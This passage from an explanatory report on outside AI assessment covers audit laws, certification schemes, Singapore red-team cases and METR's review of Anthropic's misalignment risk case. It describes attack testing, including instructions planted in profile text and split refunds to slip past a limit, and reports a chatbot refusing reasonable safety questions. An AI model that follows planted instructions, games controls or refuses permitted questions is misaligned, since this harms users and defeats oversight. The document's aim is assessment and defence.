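The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, classifies outside assessments by how they help a developer. In a confirmation exercise, assessors check the developer's own work. They may repeat its tests, assess whether the tests measure the right thing, or examine the reasoning from the results to a claim of safety. In a robustness assessment, they use their own methods, including attacks. Outsiders can also add specialist knowledge or extra staff to the developer's team.

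A developer's statement that "we worked with external safety experts" could describe any of these, though they support very different conclusions. Experts who supplement the developer's team and work under its direction carry out a first-party assessment in ISO/IEC's terms, however eminent they are. Confirmation is closest to an audit, but it stays within the developer's own approach and can miss dangers that approach overlooks. A robustness assessment can find such dangers but may not show whether the developer follows its own procedures, so an auditor would often need both.

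The Forum acknowledges that confirmation has limits. Repeating a test may require a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which are often difficult to get. A review of the test's design cannot catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs it. A review of the developer's reasoning relies on documents that describe the intended design, so it reveals little about how the system performs under stress. It can still catch faulty arguments, including the common mistake of treating a failure to find a problem as proof that none exists.

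The Forum's report describes practices that its members use or have considered, and largely leaves developers to decide when outside assessment is appropriate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) starts from the interests of the people AI systems affect. It warns that a badly designed system of assessment could ignore the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies better than the public. An assessment that confirmed a developer's claim about biological weapons could succeed by the Forum's standards, but under the Center's, a programme made up only of such assessments could still fail people whom the same AI system harms in everyday use.

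### Objections to relying on auditors

#### The company under audit pays

Premise 3 is doubtful when the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, because the auditor may want to be hired again even if the current fee does not depend on the result. Defenders of the arrangement reply that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's accounts and collapsed as a result. Andersen's collapse shows how much an auditor can lose, but that risk did not stop it from approving the accounts.

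Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and would impose a cooling-off period on people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. If the bank hired and directed the assessor, the assessor would no longer have an incentive to please the vendor. In ISO/IEC's terms this would be a second-party assessment, which suits the bank's purposes but gives other buyers less assurance of neutrality.

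#### The scope is too narrow

An honest audit can be nearly useless if its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A narrow scope is sometimes sensible, since examining every risk in every part of the bank's assistant would be unaffordable. But the audit report should list the main exclusions near its conclusion, so that readers do not mistake "we found no leaks in the chat window" for "the assistant does not leak".

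#### Findings go out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as management and safety culture, at intervals. A new release or serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would monitor fast-changing parts continuously.

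The bank could treat a report as valid only while the vendor uses the same dated model, system instructions and set of tools. If the vendor later allowed the assistant to open accounts, the conclusions about refunds might still hold, but the overall conclusion would not. This rule works only if the vendor must tell the bank about each change.

#### There are too few qualified auditors

The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and that their results are hard to compare because there are no technical standards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms pool their expertise by subcontracting or forming consortia. They also want an accreditation programme for auditors and a body to supervise them, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies.

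The UK government found a similar shortage in 2025. Firms independent of their clients were a fairly small part of Britain's AI assurance market and faced many barriers. The government planned to bring interested organisations together to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession, to work on what information assessors need from their clients, and to create an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. It saw professional certification as a later step. The government's website now marks the roadmap containing these plans as a publication of the 2024–2026 Starmer government, so the bank should check which of them the succeeding government has kept.

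Stricter entry requirements would help buyers identify competent auditors, but they could raise prices and, for a while, make the shortage worse. Desai notes that if assessments cost too much, smaller firms will go without them, including many vendors that build products on other companies' models.

### The American rules of 2026

#### Illinois requires audits of large developers

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

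The law, formally Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies this requirement to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

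Each year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with these requirements. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and must receive all the material it reasonably needs. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and take no copies.

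In a signed report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any important failures and assess the developer's internal controls. The report also describes the audit's methods, evidence and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

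The Act therefore addresses all six elements of an audit, but some more firmly than others. Its audit provisions don't expressly exclude a firm that helped design the developer's controls, although the "generally accepted auditing standards" that auditors must follow might. The developer also writes the framework that supplies many of the criteria. The framework must cover ten topics, but the developer largely decides how demanding it is, so an auditor could find full compliance with an undemanding one.

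#### California and Virginia turn to the auditors

California passed two laws that deal mainly with the people who assess AI. One of them, SB 813, became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It covers independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law. A state agency will convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for these organisations, according to the Transparency Coalition. The bill's text (California Legislature, *SB 813*) requires each designated organisation to report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting at least 12 months after its designation.

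The California State Assembly describes an earlier version that would have gone further by creating a new commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting legal requirements and another for substantially exceeding them.

AB 1405, also enacted in 2026, creates a state registry of AI auditors and prohibits unregistered auditors from offering or conducting AI audits. CIO Dive reports that the registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. For a buyer, this could mean that a firm must meet legal conditions to call itself an "AI auditor". But a registered auditor could still agree to an audit with a very narrow scope.

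Virginia's HB 797, enacted in 2026, directs a legislative commission on technology to study how the state could license independent AI auditors and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. The Coalition is not a neutral source on these laws, since it advised lawmakers on the Illinois bill and testified in favour of outside scrutiny in California.

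#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) list the companies in *AISN #83* as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and explain that "super intelligence" here simply means AI.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection for companies that train and deploy frontier models. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team that checks those controls. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

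The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord acknowledges that legislation may eventually make sense.

Desai welcomes the commitment to outside assessment but objects that the accord does not define who may carry it out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai recommends accreditation "where appropriate" and is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business if companies followed this advice. The criticism is still sound, because a company could claim to follow the accord while paying its evaluator a bonus for a favourable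 report. The Illinois law, by contrast, bans financial interests and fees that depend on the result.

#### Who these measures reach

| Measure | Status | Whom it covers | Effect on the bank's vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers | No duty to have an audit, but its developer may have to publish one |
| California SB 813 | Law since 9 September 2026 | A state agency and verification organisations | May give it a recognised organisation to hire |
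| California AB 1405 | Enacted in 2026 | Anyone who offers or conducts AI audits under the law | Its auditor may have to register |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026; licensing bill possible in early 2027 | A legislative commission | None yet |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Six companies | No commitment of its own |

Only the Illinois law requires companies to have an audit, and it applies only to frontier developers. The accord has a similar focus but no legal force. California's rules can reach ordinary vendors indirectly, through the auditors those vendors hire. Other audit requirements may follow. DLA Piper mentions a bipartisan draft of a federal law, and Illinois would let developers comply with equivalent federal rules instead of its own.

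From 2028, the bank could read the published audit of the company that developed its vendor's model, but that audit will cover mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, not refunds or account balances. It would still be useful background, because Brundage and colleagues consider an audit of a downstream company fully credible only if someone has also audited the model that company builds on. For an audit of the assistant itself, the bank would have to require one in the contract.

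## What common certificates and reports establish

Until the bank commissions its own audit, the vendor will probably offer the certificates and reports it already holds. These can cover three different things. The first is a management process, meaning how a company decides what could go wrong with its AI and who must deal with it. The second is the operation of controls, which are specific safeguards such as requiring a manager's approval before anyone changes the assistant's instructions. The third is the behaviour of a product, which testers examine by attacking the assistant and recording what it does.

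### SOC 2: the vendor's controls

SOC 2 is a report on the controls a service company applies to its information systems. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for American accountants, sets the rules, and only independent licensed accountants can issue the report. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists five areas a report can cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the vendor chooses which of the other four to add.

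A Type 1 report gives the accountant's opinion on whether the controls were in place and suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a past period, often six or twelve months. Suppose one of the vendor's controls requires a manager to approve every change to the assistant's instructions. For Type 1, the accountant might read the procedure and look at one approval. For Type 2, the accountant might pick 25 changes from the past six months and check each for an approval. Type 2 is much stronger evidence, though it still rests on samples. If all 25 changes had approvals, up to about 11% of all changes could still have lacked one, by the same calculation as for 300 attacks without a success.

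Neither type of SOC 2 report normally involves anyone attacking the assistant. *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a comparison by Limebear, describes SOC 2 as covering infrastructure and processes, not AI behaviour. The report may also leave out the developer that supplies the model, because the rules let a vendor exclude its suppliers' controls as long as the report states the exclusion. A Type 2 report covers a past period, so if that period ended in June and the vendor changed models in August, the bank has only the vendor's word for what happened after June.

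The AICPA proposed a revision of the SOC 2 criteria in October 2026. Umesh reports that it would add "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), training data, automated decisions and disclosure of AI-generated outputs. Points of focus help an accountant judge whether a control meets a criterion, but they are not compulsory tests. An accountant could therefore confirm that the vendor has a control against prompt manipulation without finding out how often manipulation succeeds. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the revision, the new criteria will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, although vendors may adopt them earlier.

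The quality of the accountant's work varies too. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, reports accountants' warnings that a push for high-volume, "fast and easy" SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity. The AICPA has issued guidance to help peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, identify risks in SOC 2 engagements.

### ISO/IEC 42001: the vendor's management of AI

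ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. It requires a company to assess its risks, decide how to treat them, check whether the treatment works and correct what doesn't. The company decides how much risk is acceptable, and the standard sets no maximum attack success rate.

Certification bodies, not ISO, issue ISO 42001 certificates, and accreditation bodies check that the certifiers are competent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes an audit in two stages. In the first, the auditors review the documents and the design of the management system. In the second, they examine how well it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

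Accredited certification for ISO/IEC 42001 is recent. The American accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that received its own in May 2025. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. New certifiers are still entering the market, and CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* reports one accreditation from July 2026. Unaccredited firms can also sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so the bank should check that the certifier's accreditation covers the standard and that the certificate's scope includes the team that builds the assistant.

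Certifiers assess management systems and products separately. BSI, a British certifier, holds three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and sells a separate assessment in which it tests a client's adapted language model on measures of quality and safety.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a related scheme called STAR for AI. It is a public registry where companies record how they meet the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a long list of controls for AI systems. When the scheme opened in October 2025, a company could reach Level 1 by answering a questionnaire about itself, while Level 2 built on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A Level 1 entry is therefore a first-party claim, but it is useful because the answers are public and specific enough for the bank to challenge. Neither level requires an outsider to test the product by attacking it.

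### A certified vendor whose assistant fails

Suppose the vendor holds an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the bank's testers then get the assistant to refund more than £50 without approval in nine of 60 attempts. The certifier examined whether the vendor had a working method for finding and treating risks. A company can have such a method and still sell a product with a serious fault, so the test result does not show that the certifier made a mistake.

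The vendor's records and its response to the nine refunds are a better test of the certificate. The records should show that the vendor had listed improper refunds as a risk, tested for them and decided what level of failure to accept. It should now log the nine refunds, find the cause, fix it and test again. If the vendor never considered improper refunds, or found the same fault in March and did nothing, either the certifier missed something or the vendor has stopped following its process since the audit.

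A control can work exactly as the vendor designed it and still fail to prevent a loss. For example, an accountant might confirm that for six months a refund system rejected every payment above £50 that lacked staff approval. A customer with a £500 claim could still persuade the assistant to pay ten refunds of £50, costing the bank £500. Only a test of the product's behaviour would be likely to reveal this, and only a working management process would make sure that somebody redesigned the control.

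Conversely, an assistant built by two careful engineers with no written procedures might resist all 60 attempts. The bank would then have good evidence about that version but very little about the next one.

### AIUC-1: controls and tests for one agent

Of the four schemes, only AIUC-1 requires tests of an agent's behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, owns the standard and launched it in 2025. The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in six domains. Its text accompanies AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system.

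| Domain | Requirements | Examples that matter to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Prevent one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Outside tests of resistance to attack; filtering of inputs in real time |
| Safety | 12 | Outside tests for harmful and out-of-scope replies |
| Reliability | 4 | Outside tests for hallucinations (invented facts) and for unsafe use of tools |
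| Accountability | 15 | A named person who approves each kind of change; activity logs; plans for failures |
| Society | 2 | Guardrails against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |

Each requirement has one or more controls. Limebear counts 130, half of them mandatory, and adds that the set depends on what the agent can do, so a voice agent faces tests that a text-only one does not. Some safeguards that a bank might assume it was getting are optional. In AIUC's mapping, flagging high-risk outputs for human review and mechanisms for intervening in real time are both optional. Human approval for sensitive tools is a supplemental control, so a certified assistant could lack the staff approval that the bank's refund rule depends on.

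The standard's mandatory requirements include outside tests for adversarial robustness, harmful outputs and hallucinations. Its list of harmful outputs is much broader than toxicity, covering distressed or angry responses, high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception. Experts from outside the vendor must repeat the tests for harmful outputs and hallucinations at least every three months. The same interval applies to tests for out-of-scope replies, customer-defined risks and tool use. The text of the adversarial robustness requirement calls for a testing programme but gives no interval.

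#### Who does what

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification process. Sigman works for Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited. The vendor first decides which agents to submit. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards, then help close them. Next, AIUC attacks the agent in its production environment. Finally, an accredited auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC says it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the auditor's material.

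The auditor and the tester therefore examine different things. BSI, which also audits for the scheme, describes its part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls, while AIUC provides the evidence about the agent's behaviour. Since AIUC also helped repair the safeguards, it is partly testing its own advice, like the consultancy that designs a vendor's refund limits and then assesses them.

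The tests can be extensive. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents and employs Limebear, reports 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, reports that the accounting firm KPMG put its aIQ Capture platform through more than 900 tests, which found no critical or major vulnerabilities. Both companies were publicising their own certificates. KPMG's result does not rule out minor faults, and Limebear does not say what share of the tests ElevenLabs' agents passed.

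#### How long a certificate holds

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, much less than the three-year cycle of ISO/IEC 42001. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* notes that the AIUC-1 certificate stays valid only if testing continues at least every three months. Auditors check the controls once a year. An assistant can still change a good deal between tests.

Between outside tests, the standard requires the vendor to test changes internally before releasing them, but only changes that require formal review, and the vendor documents which changes those are. If the vendor classes a new version of the developer's model as routine, the bank's customers could use it for nearly three months before an outside tester attacks it. AIUC itself advised the Financial Stability Board that such a change can be a reason to reassess a system.

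AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so certificates issued a year apart may cover different requirements. The vendor should state which release of the standard its certificate covers, as well as the date of issue.

#### What counts as a pass

myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* reproduces the certification control for that test. The expected evidence is a report, which must set out the risks tested, the method, the findings, and the vendor's progress in fixing problems, with deadlines. The control sets no maximum hallucination rate, so "certified" does not mean that the agent scored above a fixed mark. As the control is worded, an assistant that invented a fee in 3% of its replies might meet it if the vendor had documented the fault and scheduled a repair.

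AIUC might refuse to certify such an assistant when it reviews the file, but the bank cannot tell from the certificate alone what results would lead it to refuse. Fini's *What is the AIUC-1 standard*, a guide from another company that sells customer-service agents, says that assessors judge conformance control by control. They measure behaviour as pass rates on a set of attacks and do not combine the results into one score. The bank therefore needs those rates and must decide for itself whether 3% is acceptable for fees.

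Some requirements involve even less testing. The two requirements in the Society domain allow a vendor to "implement or document" guardrails. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to ask what testing lies behind the Safety and Society domains, because documents alone can satisfy some of their controls. Zeltser also points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor can decide what to submit and where its boundaries lie. A vendor with an assistant for pet insurance and another for bank accounts could certify the first and advertise the certificate when selling the second.

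AIUC acknowledged part of this limit when it told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates can inform a bank's checks but do not show that the bank has configured and controlled its own deployment properly. Limebear reports that companies building on ElevenLabs' certified platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met, and that the Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified its agent in four weeks, with less than two hours of engineering work to configure the tests. This saving is reasonable for controls that the platform operates, but nobody would yet have examined the bank's refund tool, fee schedules and access rights.

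### The AICPA and AIUC offering of October 2026

On 19 October 2026, Bramwell reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA and AIUC had partnered on an AI assurance certification. The two bodies describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines two existing schemes, SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The certification is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

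Buyers may want both a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate because SOC 2 covers the company's general controls, which AIUC-1 mostly leaves out, and AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent. The two are useful together only to the extent that they cover the same systems. If the SOC 2 report covers the vendor's older payment software and the AIUC-1 certificate covers a chat agent on a different cloud service, the buyer has only partial evidence about each system.

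The offering is also separate from the proposed revision of the SOC 2 criteria, although the AICPA announced both in the same month. From the end of 2027, the revision would change what accountants consider in ordinary SOC 2 reports. A vendor that already holds a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate does not automatically hold the joint one.

| Scheme | What someone examines | Who examines it, and against what | How long it holds | What it leaves untested |
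|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design of controls | An independent accountant, against the AICPA's criteria | One date | Whether the controls worked; what the assistant does |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design and operation of controls | The same | A stated past period | What the assistant does; changes since the period ended |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management process | A certification body, against the ISO/IEC standard | Three years, with annual surveillance | What the assistant does |
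| STAR for AI | Controls that the company reports | The company at Level 1; Level 2 builds on ISO/IEC 42001. Both use the AI Controls Matrix | Depends on the level and the date of the entry | What the assistant does |
| AIUC-1 | Controls and behaviour of a named agent | An accredited auditor and AIUC, against the current release | 12 months, with tests at least every three | The bank's own configuration; changes between tests |

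### An insurer that writes the standard

AIUC requires the certificate for insurance that covers losses caused by an AI agent. According to Zeltser, its founders argue that this keeps the standard rigorous, because AIUC would bear the losses on agents it certified. An ordinary certifier that passes an unsafe product keeps its fee and may suffer only in reputation, whereas an insurer has to pay claims. The insurer can also use those claims to find out which controls failed and improve the next release of the standard.

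The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss the insurer bears. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of causing a £1 million insured loss within a year, and AIUC would earn £30,000 from certifying and insuring it. The expected loss is £50,000. If AIUC bore all of it, it would lose £20,000 on average, and so would have good reason to insist on repairs. If it bore a tenth, its expected cost would be £5,000, and it would make £25,000 on average by approving the agent without repairs.

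These figures are invented, but AIUC's real share may well be small. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC earns commission on policies that a partner insurer carries and does not bear the full underwriting risk. Mindgard sells AI security testing and competes for some of the same budgets. If its account is right, much of the pressure on AIUC has to come from the partner, which could raise its prices or end the arrangement after bad results.

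Even an insurer that paid every claim itself would have a financial reason to care about only some of the harm, because its policy covers certain losses up to a limit. It pays nothing when a customer misses a deadline because of wrong advice and never complains. It can also accept a risky agent at a higher premium, because it can insure even frequent losses if they are predictable enough to price.

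The other objection is that AIUC combines several roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares it with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Vendors choose their auditors, as they do for SOC 2, but these auditors also need AIUC's approval to do the work. An auditor that often disagreed with AIUC's test results would risk losing that approval. Under ISO/IEC 42001, separate bodies write the standard, accredit the certifiers and issue the certificates, so no single company has this much influence, although the client still pays the certifier.

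AIUC discloses its commercial interest, and warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's attacks all overlook the same weakness, every certified agent may share it. The tests are still useful despite AIUC's combined roles, because thousands of attacks on a production system are better evidence of behaviour than a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The bank should take AIUC's commercial interest into account when reading the results, and have a firm that AIUC neither pays nor accredits repeat a sample of the tests.

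### Whether certified products fail less often

No published study of these schemes appears to compare how often certified and uncertified products fail in use. The figures from KPMG and ElevenLabs come from tests of certified products alone and do not include incidents among real customers.

It would be hard to study whether certification reduces failures. Careful vendors are probably more likely to seek certificates, so certified products could fail less often even if certification changed nothing. Researchers would have to compare vendors of similar size and caution, or follow the same products before and after certification. If 10% of uncertified products had a serious incident in a year and certification halved that rate, a study comparing certified and uncertified products would need about 435 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

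Incidents are also hard to count, because vendors rarely publish their failures, and those that monitor their products closely find more of them. Insurance could eventually help, since policyholders have a reason to report losses. But if an insurer covers only certified agents, its claims records would show how often those agents fail, but not whether certification made a difference, because it would have no data on uncertified agents for comparison.

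## What outside testers found in working systems

Without studies comparing certified and uncertified products, the best public evidence about products in use comes from cases in which an outside party examined a real system. These cases provide a good deal of information about how such testing works and what it costs, but usually less about the results, because the company that owns the system has a say in what is published.

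### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

The AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's regulator IMDA set up, pairs companies that use language models with specialist testing firms. The programme began as a pilot and continued as a "sandbox" in which companies can try such tests on their own applications. Two of its published cases involve systems with some of the same risks as the bank's assistant.

#### A chatbot that gives driving advice

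AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* describes a test of a chatbot on the website of an unnamed multinational insurer. Anyone can ask the chatbot about safe driving, and it answers from a public document of about 200 pages. The insurer was mainly worried that wrong advice from the chatbot could damage its reputation.

The testing firm, Verify AI, could see only the chatbot's final replies. The insurer did not disclose which model it used, what filters it had added or which passages the chatbot retrieved for each answer. The chatbot also accepted no more than 300 characters per message and stopped answering after ten consecutive questions. These limits would block some long attacks and some gradual attempts at persuasion, but they made the chatbot harder to test.

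Verify AI used three sets of questions. The first contained 10,000 questions that a language model wrote about passages from the document. A judge model then compared each answer with the passage, and simple text matching checked the citation. The second contained 100,000 questions about driving that the document might not answer, some drawn from other documents and some written by hand. The third contained 50,000 attacks. Verify AI trained stand-in models to approximate the chatbot's behaviour, used them to find promising attacks, and tried those on the chatbot itself.

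The chatbot often invented facts, and it refused many reasonable questions about safety. Many answers first counted as inaccurate were refusals, a distinction that matters for fixing the product. If a chatbot answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, refuses 200 and gets 100 wrong, its accuracy is 70%, but only a tenth of its replies would mislead a driver. Verify AI also struggled to find the causes of the invented facts. The search might have retrieved the wrong passage, or the model might have ignored the right one, and these faults need different repairs.

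People checked the judge models against human labels, and Verify AI relied most on the judges whose verdicts were most consistent. A judge that always makes the same mistake is perfectly consistent, so the comparison with human labels is the more important safeguard. That comparison can only have covered a small part of the work. Verify AI's analysis of the results took about 20 hours, in which a person reading one reply per minute could read 1,200 replies, less than 1% of the 160,000 in the three sets.

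The published account gives no error rates and does not mention any change that the insurer made afterwards.

#### Job matching on JobStreet

*Job Matching with Personalised Insights* covers a feature of JobStreet, a recruitment site owned by the SEEK group. When a candidate opens a job advertisement, a language model explains how well their profile fits the job and suggests how to stand out. SEEK wanted an outside firm, AIDX, to check whether the explanations were accurate and fair, and whether someone could manipulate the system into producing harmful text or leaking personal data.

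AIDX used a language model to invent profiles of about 30 candidates in each of three industries and checked by hand that they were realistic. SEEK paired the profiles with real job advertisements from April 2026, ran them through a copy of the live system, and sent AIDX the replies as data files. This arrangement protected real candidates' data, but it meant that SEEK ran the test of its own system. Nothing suggests that SEEK left out any replies, but AIDX would have found it hard to tell if it had. A bank could avoid this problem by letting the tester send messages directly to the test system.

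AIDX checked for invented facts by splitting each explanation into separate claims and comparing them with the profile and the advertisement. Each explanation's score was the share of its claims that had support. The account mentions both a pooled score for all claims and an average of the candidates' scores, which can differ. If one explanation makes five claims, all correct, and another makes 20, of which ten are correct, the pooled score is 60% but the average is 75%. Neither figure would fall if an explanation left out the candidate's most important qualification, because the method checks only the claims in the explanation.

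AIDX also wrote 900 reworded versions of 100 profiles to see whether the advice stayed the same when only the wording changed. In the bias tests, which used about 5,000 profiles, AIDX copied a profile, changed a detail that signalled race, gender, language background, or a prestigious employer or education, and had a judge model measure how much the advice changed. The bias tests did not cover age, religion, nationality, marital status or disability, so a good result would not be evidence that the system treats older candidates fairly.

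Contrary to the account, a change in the advice does not by itself confirm that the added detail affected the system's judgement, because replies can vary considerably between identical runs. The tester first has to measure that variation for an unchanged profile, then check whether changing the candidate's race makes the advice vary more.

For the security tests, AIDX hid harmful requests and ten kinds of attack in the candidate's profile summary. A judge model scored from 1 to 5 how far the system followed them, and people reviewed its scores and reasons. The system often ignored the harmful text and continued matching jobs, but AIDX would have preferred it to actively steer away from that text. A bank may want an assistant that ignores a planted instruction and keeps answering a question about fees.

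AIDX also warns that a crash or timeout can look like a successful defence. If an attack on the bank's assistant ends in an error message, a careless tester might count it as blocked, though the same attack could succeed when the servers are less busy. Testers should record such attempts separately and repeat them.

#### What the two cases have in common

| | Driving chatbot | Job matching |
|---|---|---|
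| What the tester received | The chatbot's replies | Files of replies from SEEK |
| Tester's time | About 38 hours | 40 working days |
| Company's time | About 8 hours | 4 working days |
| Published results | Descriptions, without rates | Descriptions, without scores |

Neither firm could rely on ready-made tests. Most tools for testing systems that retrieve documents are designed for testers who can see the retrieved passages, so Verify AI had to build its own. AIDX spent 15 of its 40 days preparing test datasets, partly because the system it tested accepts only profiles in a fixed format. AIDX recommends focusing on the most pressing risks and keeping the test material for reuse.

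Both also found that strict safeguards can make a product less useful, which a test that counts only harmful replies would miss. Both found judge models practical only with human checks, as the scoring errors described earlier would suggest. The bank could make an outside test cheaper and more informative by giving the tester the retrieved passages and the records of the assistant's tool use. Verify AI similarly calls for minimum standards of transparency towards testers.

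### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has examined a developer's argument about safety rather than a finished product. Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report explaining why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The second, from August 2026, is 186 pages long. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

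Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims. Three of these are that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material omitted from the public version, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

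Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. Their conclusion may therefore not hold for a more capable model, even if every safeguard stayed in place.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. This doesn't contradict their agreement that the risk was low, since a conclusion can be right even if the evidence offered for it is weak.

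Some of the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report could therefore have rated the monitoring too highly.

Even the internal report could contain only what Anthropic knew. The commentary on the August report mentions an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers for chemical and biological risks, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Someone testing the live filters before then might have found the gap, but a review of the company's documents would probably have missed it too.

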